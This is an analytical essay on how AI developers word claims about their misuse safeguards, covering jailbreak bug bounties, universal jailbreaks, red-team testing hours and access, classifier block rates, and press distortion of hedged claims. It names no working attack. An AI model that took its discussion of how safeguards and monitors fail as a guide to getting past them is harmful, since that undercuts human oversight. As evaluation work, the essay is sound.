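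| "robust enough for a general release" (Anthropic, 9 June 2026) | Nothing definite | The effort that a stated type of attacker must need |
| "very difficult to misuse" (Anthropic, 30 June 2026) | An easy method that anyone can repeat; anything harder is open to argument | A minimum number of hours or dollars, and the attacker's skill |
| "the strongest safeguards we've ever applied to a model" (Anthropic, 30 June 2026) | An earlier model that withstands the same attacks better | The test used on both models, with both results |
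| "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing" (Anthropic, 9 June 2026) | Proof that a participant found one during those hours | A forecast of how long a stated group will need to find one |
| One technique "blocked in over 99% of cases" (Anthropic, 30 June 2026) | A repeat of the test in which 1% or more gets through | The number of cases, and whether the attacker may vary the technique |

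In its 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that it is "difficult to identify a quantitative or precise target" for robustness. That is a fair warning to readers, but it still leaves the claim without a threshold.

"Very difficult" at least describes something people can measure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says security aims to make attacks so difficult, expensive or risky that adversaries avoid them or fail. A developer could express difficulty in hours of skilled work, expense in dollars, and risk as the chance of getting caught. Anthropic's 30 June post, like its launch post, gives no such figure for a jailbreak.

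Admitting that no safeguard is perfect doesn't specify how often safeguards fail. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic says its protections have made its models "much less likely to assist" with dangerous requests, and then that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses. The second statement means readers shouldn't expect a failure rate of zero, but it is consistent with a rate of either 0.1% or 20%.

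OpenAI describes the GPT-5.5 safeguards as its "strongest set of safeguards to date, designed to reduce misuse". It used nearly the same sentence in its launch announcement, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) quoted. The phrase "designed to reduce misuse" states an aim, so it could be true even if the safeguards failed every test. An evaluator should look for a result instead of a stated purpose.

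The 99% figure is the narrowest of these claims, though it looks the most precise. It covers one technique reported by Amazon researchers, and Anthropic trained the new classifier specifically to block the behavior in their report, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block other techniques. The percentage is also less reassuring if attackers can retry. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic adds that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, the 63% overstates the danger, but readers would need to know how Anthropic judged the detail.

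The meaning of "universal jailbreak" also affects what would refute a claim. Anthropic's launch-post definition requires access to the model as if it had no safeguards, but three weeks later the company described a universal jailbreak as unblocking "an entire class of harmful behaviors". A jailbreak that unlocked every kind of help with cyberattacks but no help with biology would be universal by the later description, and arguably not by the earlier one. OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT agent used a more practical test, in which researchers had to solve a "ladder" of several steps with a single jailbreak strategy. An evaluator should record the definition the developer was using on the day of the claim.

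Naming the harm matters because the strength of a model's safeguards can vary widely between types of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker reports that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. This 30-fold difference arose because companies had invested in protecting against a small set of requests. If a developer calls such a model "robust" without naming the harm, people who test different categories could correctly reach opposite conclusions.

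### Why "better than before" doesn't mean "good enough"

A comparative claim, such as "strongest to date", ranks safeguards against something else. A claim of sufficiency is that they are good enough for a purpose, such as public release. Developers often put the two close together, and they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a skilled attacker needed 10 hours to jailbreak a company's old model and needs 40 hours for its new one. The company can truthfully say that its safeguards are four times as hard to break. But if the attackers it worries about will persist for weeks, both models' safeguards fail. To argue from this improvement that the new safeguards are good enough, the company would have to add that the old ones were sufficient and that the new model is no more useful to attackers.

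Anthropic can't easily add the second premise for Fable 5. It says that models of this class now "present significant risks", and that it expects attackers to be motivated because the capabilities are so valuable. Fable 5 therefore needs stronger safeguards than its predecessors just to keep the risk the same. Even with the strongest safeguards Anthropic has ever applied, the risk could have gone up or down.

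Weaker safeguards aren't necessarily inadequate, either. A model that can't help much with a weapon may need very little protection, so a company could release a small model with weaker safeguards than its flagship has and still be right to call them sufficient.

Developers also regularly claim that their latest safeguards are their strongest so far. OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that it had created its "strongest suite yet" of protections for ChatGPT agent, and nine months later it said much the same about GPT-5.5. Both statements can be true, and a company that steadily improves its safeguards could make one at every launch. The claim about GPT-5.5 could be true even if the protections for ChatGPT agent were inadequate.

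Comparisons with rivals have the same weakness. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (1 September 2026) reported that Grok 4.6 was the strongest model tested on a benchmark from the company LatchBio, which checks whether models refuse disguised and hazardous biology tasks while still completing routine work. According to xAI, Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50%. The ranking may well be deserved, but a model could come first on such a benchmark with a score of 51%, and the ranking alone would not show that its safeguards were sufficient.

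Even the claim of improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic published a graph from an internal test to show that Fable 5 resists jailbreaks better than its earlier models. An automated red-teamer had 400 turns to get the model to complete a short task related to hacking, and could rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. In the caption, Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6, one of the earlier models, has no blocking cyber safeguards. Beating Opus 4.6 shows that the new safeguards have some effect, but a comparison with Opus 4.8 is more informative.

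The developer must also run the same test on both models. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) disclosed that the company had mistakenly run its refusal test with only the English prompts for earlier cards, so the new multilingual results weren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The test in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) has several thousand prompts in six languages, all of them single requests. Anyone who compared these results with those in a card from before the correction might mistake the effect of adding five languages for a change in the model.

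A comparison can still guide research and help a customer choose between products. If testers run identical attacks on two models and one withstands them much longer, they learn which safeguards work better, but this doesn't help anyone decide whether the better-protected model is safe to release.

### What "none found" allows

Anthropic's report of no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing describes past testing, so nothing that happens later can make it false. Readers care about it because they take it as evidence about the future. We can work out how strong that evidence is, at least under some simplifying assumptions.

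Suppose that every hour of testing has the same chance, p, of producing a universal jailbreak, and that the hours are independent of each other. The chance of getting through n hours without finding one is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. If p were any higher, a clean record would be so unlikely that the testers could reasonably rule it out. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

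n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

With 1,000 hours, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3% an hour. An attacker gets a new chance every hour, so at that rate someone who spends 50 hours would have a 1 − 0.997⁵⁰, or about 14%, chance of succeeding. Someone who works 40 hours a week for four weeks would have about a 38% chance. OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent involves attackers who persist for weeks or months.

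These are the highest figures that fit the evidence, and the true chance could be much lower or even zero. A thousand clean hours do rule out some rates, such as one universal jailbreak every 100 hours, because at that rate testers would almost certainly have found one. But lowering the bound for a 50-hour attacker to 1% would take about 15,000 clean hours.

The number of attackers also matters. If an attacker has a 0.3% chance of success per hour and 100 people each spend 10 hours, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them succeeds. That person could share the method with the others, so a developer can't treat each attacker's small chance as the whole risk.

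The same calculation shows why a count of zero is nearly useless without the number of requests tested. Anthropic says that, in tests by an external partner, Fable 5 complied with "zero harmful single-turn requests" about cyberattacks, even when the partner used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. It doesn't say how many requests the partner made. The upper bound on the compliance rate would be about 10% for 30 requests and about 0.1% for 3,000.

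#### Why hours aren't independent trials

The calculation assumes that each hour of testing has the same chance of success, regardless of the hours before it, but testers learn as they go. A tester in the fortieth hour knows which approaches have failed and may already have part of a working method. The chance of success probably rises with time, at least until the tester runs out of ideas.

How the hours were divided therefore matters, but Anthropic reported only the total. If 20 people spent 50 hours each, the developer has 20 trials of a 50-hour attack, and the upper bound on the success rate of such an attack is about 14%, the same as before. If 100 people spent 10 hours each, for the same total of 1,000 hours, nobody has tried a 50-hour attack. The test then provides no evidence about such an attack unless one assumes that the fiftieth hour is as likely to bring success as the first.

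Testers may also repeat each other's work. If most of them begin with the same published techniques, a second tester's failure adds little to the first's. A thousand hours of such testing might provide only as much information as a few hundred hours without repetition.

The system may change during the test, too. OpenAI gave several groups early versions of ChatGPT agent and patched weaknesses as the groups found them. The patches presumably made the final version harder to break, but hours spent testing an earlier version don't count as tests of the version the public gets.

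#### Skill, access and stopping time

The skill of the testers can matter more than the number of hours. The UK AI Security Institute made early progress against Fable 5, while the bug bounty found no universal jailbreak. Quartz (2026) reported a larger total from Anthropic, thousands of hours of testing by the US and UK governments and outside organizations, again without a universal jailbreak. Adding these hours together would hide the most informative result, that one skilled team got further than the others in a short time.

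Testers' access also varies widely. To test ChatGPT agent, OpenAI recruited 16 people with biosafety-related PhDs, who used a version of the ordinary web interface. FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent over two weeks. OpenAI gave the UK institute information that no ordinary user has, including its policy text and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. The institute found seven universal attacks, which OpenAI says it patched. An hour of the institute's testing is clearly more informative than an hour of testing by someone without that information.

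Giving testers extra access can also make a test too pessimistic. Real attackers can't see a monitor's reasoning, and a company may ban them long before they finish, whereas testers usually have permission to continue. So the 14% shows only how high the success rate could plausibly be when no test attack succeeded, even if the testers are as good as the attackers. It isn't an estimate of how often real attackers would succeed.

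It is easy to overlook how the decision to stop testing affects the result. Bounty hunters stop when the prize no longer seems worth the effort, but a criminal may be after a far larger one. The developer also chooses when to publish. Suppose a company patches its system whenever someone breaks it, restarts the count, and announces the first 1,000 hours without a break. If the patches did nothing and the chance of a break stayed at 0.3% an hour, each restart would still have a 5% chance of reaching 1,000 hours, and after enough restarts the company would get there by luck. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but readers can rule it out only if a developer says when it started counting and whether it fixed the length of the test in advance.

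#### When a study finds "no significant uplift"

A similar problem arises when researchers look for a difference and don't find one. OpenAI asked people without a biology background to answer questions about producing anthrax or the toxin abrin. Some used ChatGPT agent, while others had only ordinary resources such as search engines. The average score on the abrin questions was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the anthrax questions, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it.

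OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and concluded that the agent didn't have one, which the data support. But later in the card, OpenAI cites the study as having "demonstrated" that there is little risk of users piecing together dangerous information, because the novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". The data don't support this stronger claim. Based on the published margins of error, and treating the two groups as independent, the abrin result is compatible with no gain or with a gain of nearly 15 percentage points. The study also gave people an hour for each quiz, while the attacker in OpenAI's threat model has weeks. To make the claim testable, OpenAI would have to say how large a gain would be too large and run a study big enough to detect a gain of that size.

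### Studies of how developers word their cards

The closest thing to a systematic survey covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on the hosting site Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. A search for keywords from a US government list of AI risks found terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in the documentation of 256 models.

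Chae and colleagues criticize many of these cards for "non-operational safety claims". These are general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer tested the model, what failures it saw, or which attacks weaken the safeguards. Such a warning leaves nearly all of the eight slots empty. It also can't be refuted, because "may" is consistent with the model producing harmful content or never doing so. A developer can avoid testing by vaguely admitting danger as easily as by vaguely claiming safety.

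The study's main text doesn't give the number of cards that contain non-operational claims, so readers can't tell whether the problem affects a third of them or nearly all. A keyword search also can't distinguish a detailed test report from a one-line disclaimer that contains the same term. The 500 cards aren't independent pieces of evidence, because their wording clustered by developer, which suggests that companies often reuse their text. A model's popularity had almost no bearing on the amount of safety information in its documentation.

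Unlike the developers of Fable 5 or ChatGPT agent, developers of open-weight models generally can't monitor conversations or ban users once people have downloaded the weights, so they have less to report about such safeguards in their cards. Chae and colleagues propose a template for reporting concrete, checkable observations under realistic misuse. They say it isn't meant for closed models, but asking for such observations would suit those models just as well.

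An older and much larger study found similar problems. According to Chae and colleagues, Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 model cards in 2024 and found notable deficiencies in how the cards described limitations and evaluation procedures. With so many cards, a few careless developers are unlikely to explain the result. But the study covered documentation in general, and most of the models were probably far too weak to need safeguards against misuse for weapons or serious cyberattacks.

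The only comparison of the leading companies is small. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026), also by Samadi, examines eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, ranging from GPT-4's system card to Meta's report on its Muse Spark model. Samadi finds that developers repeatedly condense their internal tests into scores or labels, tie them to a named policy, support them with selected tables and caveats, and then present the release as acceptable. Meta's report does fairly well because it separates the risk before safeguards from the risk after them. This shows readers how much of the conclusion depends on the safeguards, although they still need to know how Meta tested them.

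Samadi chose the eight documents by hand and interpreted them alone, so another reader might pick different documents or see a different pattern. The documents also span several years in which reporting changed a lot, and all of them predate Fable 5. The comparison helps identify habits of wording, but it can't show how common they are.

None of these studies counts how often developers leave out the attacker, the threshold or the duration when they say that their misuse safeguards are adequate. Two people could measure this by separately filling in the eight slots for every such claim in a year's system cards and then comparing their answers. If they disagreed about what a claim covered, its wording would probably be the cause.

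## Judging what readers will take the wording to mean

A safeguard claim can be true and testable and still leave readers believing that a model is better protected than it is. Readers infer more than a claim states, usually without noticing, and a developer can often predict what they will infer. An evaluator should therefore work out what a typical reader will conclude from a claim and check whether the evidence supports that conclusion too. These inferences can also matter legally, because advertising rules cover some implied claims.

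### What readers add to a true sentence

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how this happens in his essay "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which means telling them as much as they need, having evidence for it, staying relevant and being clear. If the literal meaning of a remark falls short of this, listeners infer a further meaning that would make it cooperative. Grice called this further meaning a conversational implicature.

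Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a bug bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Literally, this describes only what happened during those hours. But a reader will assume that Anthropic mentions the hours because 1,000 is enough to show that the safeguards are hard to break, though Anthropic doesn't say so. The reader may also assume, again without Anthropic saying so, that it would have mentioned anything else alarming that the participants found.

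Grice noticed that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. Suppose Anthropic had written that the bounty produced no universal jailbreaks, though it did produce several narrower ones. The sentence would be consistent, but many readers would feel misled by the first half alone. If Anthropic had instead added "though it did produce one universal jailbreak", it would have contradicted itself. Evaluators can therefore test a claim by adding a clause that denies something a reader might conclude from it. If the result is consistent but surprising, the developer implied the conclusion without stating it.

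Readers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same word. A specialist who reads "no universal jailbreaks" may suspect that testers found narrower ones, because otherwise the company would have written "no jailbreaks". A newcomer may think "universal jailbreak" is just the full name for a jailbreak and conclude that the testers found nothing.

Grice's account assumes that the speaker is trying to be helpful, but a company launching a product also wants to sell it. A skeptical reader ought to infer less beyond the company's literal wording than they would with a friend. Experiments on advertising suggest that people often don't make this adjustment.

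### How people remember hedged advertisements

In *Memory for Implied Versus Directly Stated Advertising Claims*, Harris, Trusty and colleagues (1989) had young adults read a story containing advertising slogans. Each slogan had a strong version, such as "Alka-Seltzer stops common aches", and a weak one, such as "Alka-Seltzer helps lessen common aches". The participants then tried to recall the brands and products and took a multiple-choice test on what the slogans had claimed. They often remembered the weak version as the strong one but seldom made the opposite mistake. The hedge did not affect how well they recalled the brands and products.

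If people treat safeguard claims the same way, many who read that safeguards "significantly reduce" misuse will later remember that they prevent it, even though the hedge kept the developer's sentence accurate. But in the same experiment, participants who remembered correctly were more confident about the weak claims than about the strong ones, so readers who do notice a hedge may remember it.

Reading closely protects people from some misleading wording but makes them more vulnerable to other kinds. Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, compared readers who were more and less involved in what they read. Only the less involved readers were deceived when an advertiser placed a qualification inconspicuously, because finding it took detailed reading. With unfinished comparisons, such as "better" without "than what", the more involved readers were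 deceived because they completed the claim themselves as they read.

Johar also found that less involved people may draw no conclusion while reading an advertisement, then complete the claim when a researcher asks about it. Some of the deception that experimenters attribute to advertisements could therefore come from their own questions.

People can probably learn to distinguish what a text implies from what it asserts. Bruno and Harris (1980), in *The effect of repetition on the discrimination of asserted and implied claims*, studied repeated exposure and critical training, and reported that participants became less inclined over time to accept implied claims as true. People who read system cards for a living have had a lot of this kind of practice, which most readers of a launch post have never had.

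### What people understand by "we believe" and "very likely"

Even professionals who want to understand each other can interpret the same words for probability differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent described an American intelligence estimate of March 1951 which warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the writers had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate what odds they had in mind. Their odds in favor of an attack ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

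The board members had worked on the text together and agreed on every word, so careful drafting evidently doesn't guarantee a shared meaning. The people who write a system card could easily agree on its wording and still understand it differently.

Kent proposed a table of odds in which "almost certain" meant about 93% and "probable" about 75%, and he listed "we believe" as a synonym for "probable". OpenAI wrote of ChatGPT agent, "We believe this risk to be sufficiently minimized". Under Kent's table, that would mean there was about a one in four chance that the risk was not sufficiently minimized. OpenAI presumably meant to express more confidence than that, but readers can't tell how much more.

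In the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, analysts and policy officers gave the odds they thought such words expressed. For "believe", both groups most often answered 70%, but only 55% of the analysts and 54% of the policy officers came within ten points of that figure. Anthropic used "suggests" in the Fable 5 system card when describing how hard its cyber safeguards are to break. The analysts' most common answer for that word was 60%, and 58% of them came within ten points of it. Answers also varied for "serious possibility". The most common was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy officers, and about half of each group came within ten points of their group's figure.

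Publishing definitions does not guarantee that readers will apply them. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, assigns a numerical range to each of its probability terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked people to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and give a number for each term. The readers' numbers differed significantly from the official ones, even with the panel's guidelines in front of them.

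Budescu (2016) reported that in every sample, the public interpreted the panel's terms as much closer to 50% than the panel intended. In the experiment he described, one group saw the panel's sentences with its translation table, and the other saw the numbers inside the sentences, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second format was highly beneficial. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, that with words alone the panel's message "would be diluted", because most readers interpret the terms conservatively.

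This is the opposite of what happened with the headache remedy, but the two results don't conflict, because the experiments tested different things. People remembered "helps lessen", a weak description of an effect, as a stronger one, and they judged "very likely", a strong statement of probability, to be weaker. If a developer writes in one paragraph that its safeguards "help reduce" misuse and that a successful attack is "very unlikely", readers may overestimate both how well the safeguards work and how likely an attack is to succeed.

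It would help if developers used terms the way their readers already do. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) noted that organizations' lists of words for expressing uncertainty vary greatly and that researchers had tested only a few of them. It developed methods of building such lists from evidence about how people understand the words. Anthropic's correction to the Fable 5 system card showed that it treats "low" and "very low" risk as different levels, but readers given only the words will probably interpret both as closer to the middle of the scale than Anthropic intends.

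### Experiments on AI labels and warnings

The closest experiments on AI concern warnings to users, summaries of risk and attitudes to safeguards in general. None tested how people interpret a sentence about misuse safeguards.

The largest study is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), with 2,610 participants. Each participant spent eight turns discussing a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw no label, while others saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy. The plain notice had no measurable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust slightly, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who saw the warning trusted the chatbot less than about 57% of those who saw no label did. The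 warnings had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that warns people about risks while they use a chatbot. Afterwards, participants thought the chatbot's answers were less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots didn't change. In a follow-up survey, 13 people described the tool in terms such as a reminder, a check, a source of reassurance or a safety net. If a warning can reassure people, a paragraph about residual risk might too, by making the developer seem careful.

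A survey of AI researchers came closest to testing a safeguard claim, although the safeguards protected the AI rather than the public. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 525 researchers imagined that they worked at a company and had come to believe its largest model was conscious. Some were told that there were safeguards against the model suffering, some were told that there were none, and the rest were told nothing about safeguards. On a scale from −2 to 2, average support for the project was 0.54 with safeguards, −0.60 without them and 0.52 when they weren't mentioned.

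So merely stating that safeguards existed had almost no effect, while stating that they didn't exist had a large one. Perhaps the researchers assumed that a company would take precautions unless someone told them otherwise, or perhaps they gave little weight to safeguards that nobody had described. If the first explanation is right, a developer benefits from not mentioning that a safeguard is missing.

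*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits with a full report. The participants were 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. All three groups preferred the card; among the developers and compliance experts, 58% did. A preference for short documents means that many people will never reach a qualification that appears late in a long report.

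#### How far the other results carry over

The advertising results probably carry over best to launch posts, because companies also write those to sell something and people also skim them. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size, since the participants were often students and the products were familiar. Most people know from experience that pain relievers don't always work, but they have no such experience with classifiers, so they may depend even more on the developer's wording.

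Readers of system cards are more expert, but Kent's colleagues were experts too, and they still disagreed about what a vague word meant. The climate results apply to statements about how likely an attack is to succeed, but less well to words like "robust", which don't express a probability. The climate panel had published its definitions, but developers usually don't attach numbers to their words, so there is little reason to expect their readers to agree more closely.

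### How one sentence changed in the press

Most people learn about a model's safeguards from news reports, if at all. In the launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the outside organizations it had engaged had found no universal jailbreaks "on long-form agentic tasks so far", meaning long jobs in which the model works through many steps by itself. In the same sentence, Anthropic mentioned that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and in the next it admitted that complete prevention was probably impossible.

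SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5* reported instead that independent testers "failed to uncover critical bypasses, underscoring the robustness of the safeguards". CNA's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*, a Reuters report, said the company had tested extensively "to ensure that users could not manipulate the new model". Anthropic itself shortened the sentence three days after the launch, in a statement on the US government's order to suspend access to the model. The table shows which qualifications remain in each version.

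| Qualification in the launch post | Anthropic, 12 June | SecurityWeek | CNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testers found no "universal" jailbreaks | Kept | Changed to "critical bypasses" | Lost |
| The result covers long-form agentic tasks | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| "so far" | Kept, as "yet" | Lost | Lost |
| The UK institute made progress | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Complete prevention is probably impossible | Kept | Lost | Lost |

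The most important detail lost is the UK institute's progress, which was the only specific evidence in the sentence that the safeguards might fail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the institute among several groups that tested the safeguards "for thousands of hours in total", then reports that no testers had yet found a universal jailbreak. Quartz then listed the institute among the testers, "none of which found a universal jailbreak". That is true, but it gives readers a reason for confidence in the safeguards, whereas the launch post's account of the institute's work had given them a reason for doubt. To its credit, Anthropic was blunter about the future in the statement than in the launch post, writing that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

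Other articles strengthened the overall verdict. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company was confident the guardrails were "enough to ensure" that dangerous skills stayed out of the wrong hands, whereas Anthropic had written "robust enough for a general release". Axios, which had used "prevent" near the start of its article, wrote only at the end that Anthropic "believes" the safeguards make the model safe enough for release, so someone who read only the beginning would have missed the attribution.

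Some journalists conveyed the uncertainty about the safeguards despite limited space. *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026), a New York Times report in The Straits Times, put "safe" in quotation marks, said that hackers "may struggle" to use the model for attacks, and added that guardrails aren't always reliable. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, from the newsletter The Batch, reported Anthropic's warning that its precautions were imperfect. Neither article mentioned the UK institute's progress.

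Press coverage can also drop the hedge from an admission of weakness. Anthropic wrote in its June statement, "We suspect that perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible". Android Authority reported this as "a technical impossibility at present". A reader of that version might think experts had proved that perfect resistance is impossible for now, and excuse safeguards that could have been better.

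These are only a few articles about one launch, so they can't show how often journalists drop qualifications. Anthropic was also partly responsible for readers missing the qualifications. It put the phrase "made safe for general use", from the opening of its post, in the short description that search engines and social networks can display with a link, so people who saw only that description saw the strongest version of the claim.

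### Which wording misleads, and in which direction

Absolute verbs such as "prevent" and "ensure" make protection look stronger than it is when the evidence covers only some attackers. A reporter who copies a sentence containing "prevent" word for word from a press release may still be wrong if the developer explained the limits somewhere else.

Comparisons that don't say what the safeguards are being compared with have the same effect on readers, and Johar's results suggest that attentive readers are especially likely to be misled. Someone thinking hard about "stronger safeguards" will want to know what they are stronger than, and may conclude that they are stronger than attackers can overcome. Naming the earlier model used for comparison prevents this misreading.

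Figures for effort, such as hours of testing, impress people because they sound like results. Readers seem to have good reason to take them that way, since a company would hardly mention a number it thought was too small. The number's meaning can also change when others report it. SecurityWeek described the bug bounty as "spanning over 1,000 hours", which could mean that the program ran for about six weeks. IBM's *Anthropic launches most powerful AI model yet, with new safety guardrails* described external researchers who spent more than 1,000 hours on testing. That sounds like a team of specialists, whereas a bug bounty may attract people of very different ability.

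A claim misleads people who read quickly when its disclaimer is placed far from it. These readers probably include many journalists, who may have an hour to cover a launch post and its system card. Specialists are more likely to find the disclaimer, so they may not see why anyone was misled.

#### When caution hides real protection

Heavy hedging also has drawbacks. If readers take probability words to mean something closer to 50% than the developer intended, calling a successful attack "very unlikely" may persuade them that it is only somewhat unlikely. A regulator might then treat a well-protected model much like a poorly protected one, and a customer might choose a competitor that makes bolder claims. Developers would then have less reason to word their claims carefully.

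Readers can miss a result, good or bad, if it is poorly placed. In the caption of one graph, Anthropic mentioned that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. If people tried hard to find one, this is a stronger finding than much of what appears in the main text. A hurried reader would miss both this finding and the caption's warning that the graph's own tasks were mostly simple.

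Some people will discount safeguards whatever the developer writes. In Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*, Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger dismissed the idea that Fable 5 was safe, saying that such safeguards had repeatedly failed against "even the laziest adversary". The same article quoted the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, whose early tests found that the cyber safeguard held up under sustained pressure over many turns. Guillemet was relying on the record of earlier models, so O'Reilly's tests of Fable 5 itself are more relevant, though they cover only the first days. Vague wording makes it hard for a skeptic to see how new safeguards differ from the ones that failed.

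Readers don't always take in precise wording either. Kent called the colleagues who resisted his table "poets", and he conceded that there were probably as many poets among readers as among writers. Such readers take only a general impression from even an exact sentence. Kent deplored this but had no solution.

### Asking readers what they understood

The most reliable way to learn what a sentence conveys is to show it to people who haven't seen the evidence and ask them about it. A developer could do this before publishing, and an evaluator could do it afterwards. The first question should be open-ended, such as "What did you learn about whether people can misuse this model?", because a leading question can produce the inference it was meant to detect. A useful second question is Kent's, about odds. For example, if 100 skilled people each spent a month trying to get the model's help with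 a cyberattack, how many would succeed?

A researcher could test whether the wording itself makes a difference by randomly assigning readers to the launch-post version or the system-card version and comparing their numbers. The test would need about 480 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.18 standard deviations, the largest change in trust that the sycophancy warnings produced. Ten colleagues would still be enough to reveal a disagreement among readers as wide as the one on Kent's board.

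## Worked example: Anthropic's 2025 report on "robust to persistent attempts"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a standard called ASL-3, which requires safeguards "robust to persistent attempts" to misuse a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company applied these safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic believed the safeguards met the standard, but also that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

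In a second report that month, Anthropic explained how it interpreted the standard, how it had tested the safeguards and how often it expected them to fail. Developers seldom interpret their own standards in public, and this report also contains a numerical forecast that later evidence could disprove.

### From "robust" to "significant obstacles"

Anthropic interprets the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help individuals obtain and use a CBRN weapon, and to put "significant obstacles" on those paths. It counts only the harm that highly capable AI adds beyond what attackers could do with the tools they had in 2023. This baseline is demanding because Anthropic can't discount a new model's help on the grounds that other recent models already provide it.

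The second task is easier than the standard's wording suggests. "Robust" describes how attacks turn out, but an obstacle can be significant even if persistent attackers eventually get past it.

Anthropic concedes that its policy could be read more strictly, as requiring it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, or as requiring safeguards that are 100% effective. It rejects both readings because the policy never states that the standard is that strict. The policy also requires monitoring and quick repairs, which would be pointless if nothing could ever get through. It also calls for "proportional" and "iterative" risk management, which Anthropic thinks rules out measures whose burdens far outweigh their benefits.

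These are good reasons to reject the two interpretations Anthropic describes, but a critic could instead rely on a more moderate test in the policy, which Anthropic reprints in an appendix. It required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. This test allows occasional failures and repairs, but it is still about whether attackers succeed. Anthropic lists its red-teaming results as the evidence that it met this test, yet states its overall conclusion in terms of obstacles and difficulty.

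Two other criteria in the appendix are harder to check. Anthropic had to make "a compelling case" that it had mapped the threats well enough, but it keeps the details of its threat models internal. That is reasonable, since describing the most likely paths to a weapon could help someone follow them. But it means outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic chose the right paths, which is the first of its two tasks.

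Anthropic also had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was within the accepted range. It lists things it will monitor, such as leaked credentials and public jailbreaks, but doesn't say how many would put the risk outside that range.

Anthropic also says that when it made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them, and that the standard was meant to end this. That is a plausible account of what it intended. But the standard refers to persistent attempts, and it is much harder to stop someone who keeps trying than to stop people who copy a prompt from the internet.

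### The attacker Anthropic has in mind

Anthropic assumes that the attacker has a basic scientific or technical background and needs "substantial and persistent guidance", meaning dozens of queries over weeks or months. It provisionally excludes from its main analysis threats that require only a short interaction, such as getting a good plan in one session and carrying it out without further help. It says it can't be confident about how likely such threats are. It still expects the safeguards to help against them, but is less sure.

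There is some reason to doubt this exclusion. thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an attacker might be stuck on only one or a few steps, so a single conversation could make a large difference. Anthropic itself wrote in 2025 that making these weapons often involves "one or more bottleneck steps". If a model could get an attacker past the only step they couldn't manage alone, they wouldn't need weeks of guidance.

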